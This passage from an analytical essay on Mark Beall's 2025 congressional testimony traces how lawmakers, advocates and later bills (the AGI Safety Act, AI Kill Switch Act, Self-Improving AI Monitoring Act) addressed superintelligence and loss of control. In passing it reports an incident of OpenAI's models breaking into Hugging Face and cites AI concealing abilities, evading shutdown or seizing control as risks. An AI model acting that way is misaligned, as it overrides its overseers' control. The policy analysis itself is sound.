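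Mahnken told Moulton that the world was "so far from" such an agreement because nobody knew how AI would develop. When asked which norms mattered most, he named none and suggested that the United States lead its allies toward a democratic approach. His caution was reasonable, since lasting rules are hard to write for a technology that changes every few months. But uncertainty is also a reason to start talking early, especially about dangers that neither side wants. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

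Mahnken also suspected, wrongly, that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks of AI. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that people might fail to control advanced AI. In September 2024 a Chinese government standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that lists the possibility that AI could replicate itself and try to seize control from people.

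Such documents do not show that Chinese companies act on the warnings. Clark told the committee in written answers that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American companies, had published no policy committing it to test its models for dangerous capabilities. That supports a narrower version of Mahnken's concern but does not justify assuming Beijing would refuse to discuss the danger.

### Washington and Shenzhen

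In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold such discussions. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), they would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

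The governments had not adopted Beall's subject, despite the dialogue's name. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called the talks simply a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The agenda is therefore much broader than the narrow talks Beall proposed and need not include loss of control. The governments also did not wait for uncontrollable systems to appear imminent, so the timing is closer to his written statement than to his spoken testimony.

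Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement concerns the first two of Beall's areas, strategic stability and lethal autonomy. It could also reduce a danger Mahnken raised at the hearing, that Chinese commanders might trust an algorithm's prediction of victory and start a war they could not win.

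However, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work, and Voice of America found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that someone switched the system on. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump also said he and Xi saw a need for "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. Neither government has announced any limit on building superintelligence or any way of verifying one.

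## How lawmakers and AI safety advocates responded

Several members of the committee clearly took superintelligence seriously, but few of them discussed it with Beall. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript, all 14 members who asked questions put at least one to Clark, whose company was building the technology, but only seven put one to Beall by name. Four asked him about chip smuggling, state laws, overseas data centres and espionage. The other three, Moulton, Tokuda and Moran, came closer to his main concern, asking about international norms, loss of control and automated AI research. Nobody asked him about his main request to Congress on superintelligence, which was classified testing, or about his proposed dialogue with China.

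### What members took from the testimony

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest "existential threats". Beall had not used the word "existential" aloud. He called the situation an "existential challenge" in his written statement (Beall, 2025), but changed this to "strategic challenge" when he spoke.

Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether this could harm the world even if the United States kept control of its own. She also asked whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could produce an independent AI that every government would have to contend with.

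These questions show a limit of any strategy that relies on an American lead. A Chinese system that escaped control could threaten Americans however safe their own systems were. Export controls might delay such a system but would not make it safer, and a developer trying to catch up with fewer chips might use less of its compute for safety tests. These risks are a good reason for the talks with Beijing that Beall wanted.

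Tokuda had used most of her five minutes on budget cuts and infrastructure, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing. Clark's written answers from that September are public, but it is unclear whether Beall replied.

Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He understood Beall to mean that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concluded that "we have got to win". In his spoken testimony, however, Beall had said that a crisis could follow if *any* nation developed superintelligence, a danger that winning does not remove. Johnson then asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," Mahnken said, adding that he worried Americans would tie themselves in knots over everything that might go wrong.

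Beall was partly responsible for this reading. He had introduced his proposals as a way to ensure "American dominance" and "American victory", and a frightened, patriotic listener could easily conclude that the country should hurry. Moran similarly presented two of Beall's recommendations, the Remote Access Security Act and limits on publishing powerful models, to Clark as ways to win the race. He also described the publishing limits as keeping the CCP from getting information through "open-source documents", although Beall had been talking about the weights of finished models.

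Torres saw superintelligence as a prize for the first country to reach it. He put all his questions to Clark, so Beall had no chance to respond to him. Clark accepted only part of Torres's comparison with the Manhattan Project. He pointed out that private companies had built the leading AI systems, but he agreed that the energy and compute for them should be in the United States.

Torres spent much of his remaining time arguing for more electricity. He said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States just over 50, and he criticised the plan to repeal most tax credits for clean energy. He closed by asking whether the 2022 export controls had been badly designed. He had heard that some chips China could still buy moved data to and from memory faster than the best chips. Clark did not answer directly, but said the Commerce Department needed more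 technical staff to design and monitor the rules.

### The AGI Safety Act

Raja Krishnamoorthi raised the danger of AI in his opening statement, before any witness spoke. He played a film clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and described it as the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army. He then announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

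Beall's testimony therefore cannot have prompted the bill. Krishnamoorthi had mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a bunker before the company released AGI, and Beall referred back to this when he told members to pay attention to what the builders of these systems were doing.

Krishnamoorthi also went further than Beall, who asked Congress to measure the risks but did not propose a ban on release. Krishnamoorthi said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe". The bill would have required AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey human laws, but nobody knows how to ensure this, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025). Strict enforcement would have amounted to a ban on AGI, while accepting weaker evidence could have let companies release systems whose safety nobody had established.

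Some advocates tried to help write the bill. *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, urged readers to contact members of Congress, meet them and suggest provisions. One commenter pointed out that Chinese developers could still produce more dangerous models first, and another thought even an extraordinarily successful law would remove only a very small part of the risk.

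Krishnamoorthi does not appear to have introduced the bill. He ran for the Senate instead of seeking another House term and conceded the Democratic primary to Juliana Stratton on 17 March 2026, according to the Daily Herald's *Krishnamoorthi concedes to Stratton in tight Democratic Senate duel* (2026). He leaves Congress in January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse, so another member would have to take up the idea.

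### State laws and "unemployable" people

Beall told LaHood that federal safeguards should override state AI laws, a position that suited neither side in that week's dispute. The moratorium before Congress would have blocked the state laws without providing federal safeguards, and Beall did not say whether members should vote for it without them. Clark gave a clearer answer, telling Moulton that without a federal framework, the country should keep the option of acting at state level.

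The Senate soon voted to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, as Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, discussed in *Senate Strikes AI Law Moratorium, Courts Rule on Copyright Cases*. The hearing probably had little effect on the vote, since opposition was already strong. *Washington is waking up to AGI* (2025), an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, reported that Republican senators including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had asked their leader to drop the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, had attacked it in the *Washington Post*.

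At the very end of the hearing, Ro Khanna asked Clark what to do as AI affected entry-level work. Khanna mentioned changing the tax code to favour hiring people over robots and creating a Roosevelt-style employment programme for the young. Clark recommended collecting data from AI companies, and repeated this when Khanna asked for something more.

Khanna then asked the rest of the panel, and Beall volunteered. He said AI companies openly wanted to replace people in all jobs, and he feared people would become "not just unemployed" but "unemployable". He distrusted the industry's talk of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and said this sort of digital utopia led only to "the gulag".

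Beall did not explain how a basic income would lead to prison camps. One plausible argument is that people would lose their bargaining power. Governments need people to work, fight and pay taxes, so people can win concessions by refusing. If machines did the work and the fighting, people would depend on payments that they could not force anyone to continue. Mowshowitz read the warning roughly this way. He doubted that people could safely rely on gifts, property rights and goodwill, and he thought the problem would remain even if researchers learned to align AI.

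The worry is reasonable, but Beall's conclusion is much too strong. Pensioners already live largely on state payments, and in democracies they defend those payments by voting. It is unclear whether votes would protect people as well if nobody needed their labour. Beall did not discuss this question, and none of his "protect, promote, prepare" measures dealt with employment.

### Praise for the hearing and praise for Beall

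AI safety advocates welcomed the hearing, mostly because of what the lawmakers said. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, thought members had shown an awareness of AGI that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. He cited questions from seven of them, including three Republicans, and believed this wave of concern was more grounded and more likely to last than the one in spring 2023. His article quotes nothing Beall said, and Beall's name appears only because Tokuda and Johnson addressed him.

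Two days after the hearing, Abby Babby (2025) argued in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* that policymakers already knew AI was important, so advocates should now concentrate on what the United States ought to do about it. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people who work on AI safety exchange ideas. It did not mention Beall, but the advice applies to his testimony, which gave members of Congress several reasons for alarm and few details they could write into law.

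Peter Wildeford's post "Congress Has Started Taking AGI More Seriously" was the most enthusiastic response. He called the session the most serious congressional discussion of AGI in history, and he drew more on Beall's ideas than Hashim or Babby did. In the passages Mowshowitz quoted, Wildeford identified three connected challenges: commercial competition, loss of control and mass unemployment. The first two are Beall's two races, and the third comes from Beall's answer to Khanna. Wildeford was not a neutral judge, since Beall had cited his institute's research and Wildeford later joined Beall's network.

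Mowshowitz assessed Beall's argument most closely. He liked the distinction between the two races and agreed that the race to superintelligence was the one that mattered, because by default everyone would lose it. He also thought Beall had said what was needed about jobs. But he criticised Beall for accepting the fashionable idea that America must spread its "AI tech stack" around the world. He thought it mattered who owns and uses the chips, and that officials learn very little from counting how many chips American companies sell.

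This is a fair criticism of Beall's opening statement, which treated wider deployment as a goal in itself. It applies less well to his answer to Johnson, in which he preferred foreign data centres controlled by American cloud companies to locally controlled ones.

Mowshowitz was much harder on others. He thought that for most of the hearing, participants assumed that beating China was what mattered, often without explaining what winning would mean. He accused Clark of withholding how bad Anthropic knew the situation was, and was exasperated that Clark did not simply say yes when Khanna asked about mandatory checks on high-risk systems.

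Published criticism of Beall seems scarce, and Mowshowitz's was mild. This is probably due more to how little attention Beall received than to agreement with him. For example, Allen's podcast spent about seven minutes on the hearing, between copyright rulings and DeepSeek, and its title described the subject as "Congress Talks AGI". The news was that members of Congress were discussing AGI at all, and Beall was one of three witnesses at the hearing.

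### Beall's return to Congress in 2026

Lawmakers invited Beall to discuss AI again on 16 April 2026, at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". By then, members were raising the worst possibilities themselves. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not respond to AI's effects on constituents.

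*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, covers Beall's contribution in one sentence. He warned that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress did not act on key national security concerns. He may have said more about superintelligence, but the reported warning is about commercial and military competition.

Robert Atkinson, founder of the technology think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, took a different view of the danger, telling members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can evidently still agree on research, so Beall probably missed an opportunity by leaving his own call for such funding out of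 his 2025 testimony.

In July 2026 Beall endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, a much stronger measure than the ones he had put to the committee a year earlier. The bill, introduced by Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require large AI developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. According to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day. The government could act if, for example, a system tried to conceal its abilities or evade shutdown.

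Beall again argued that caution speeds up development. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). He argued that developers who could monitor and stop their AI agents would release products sooner and win customers from those who couldn't. The argument resembles Clark's comparison with airbags and seat belts and has the same weakness. A reliable shutdown system may well attract customers, but an order to stop a valuable model would cost its developer money, which is why the bill needs fines.

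The announcement also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported guaranteed shutdown capability. The institute is closely tied to Beall's network, so the figure is weaker evidence of public opinion than an independent poll would be.

### How much influence the testimony had

Members' remarks at the hearing show that they paid attention, but not that Beall changed how anyone voted. Moolenaar already supported chip tracking, Krishnamoorthi had already announced his bill, and Torres and Johnson still talked about winning. Better evidence of influence would be a member who reversed a position after hearing Beall, or a sponsor who credited him with an idea.

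Moran is the person Beall is most likely to have influenced. He asked Beall for a red line, said he "absolutely" agreed with the answer, and a year later sponsored a shutdown bill that Beall's organisation supported. But Moran had described the risk of AI systems doing their own research before Beall answered him, so he did not learn of it from that exchange. Moran and Lieu justified the bill by citing more recent events, mainly the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

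That incident is also part of the case for another bill close to Beall's concerns. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office, described the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a way to track how well leading systems can do AI research on their own. This is nearly the line Beall drew for Moran. The bill's sponsors, Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, were not at the 2025 hearing.

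The AI Policy Network's lobbyists may have influenced these bills in private meetings, which would leave little public trace. Beall's testimony could have helped them get those meetings. His profile at the Institute for Security and Technology, *Mark Beall*, lists his appearance before Congress among his credentials. But the announcement of the Kill Switch Act lists his network only as a supporter, with no mention of anyone there helping to write the bill.
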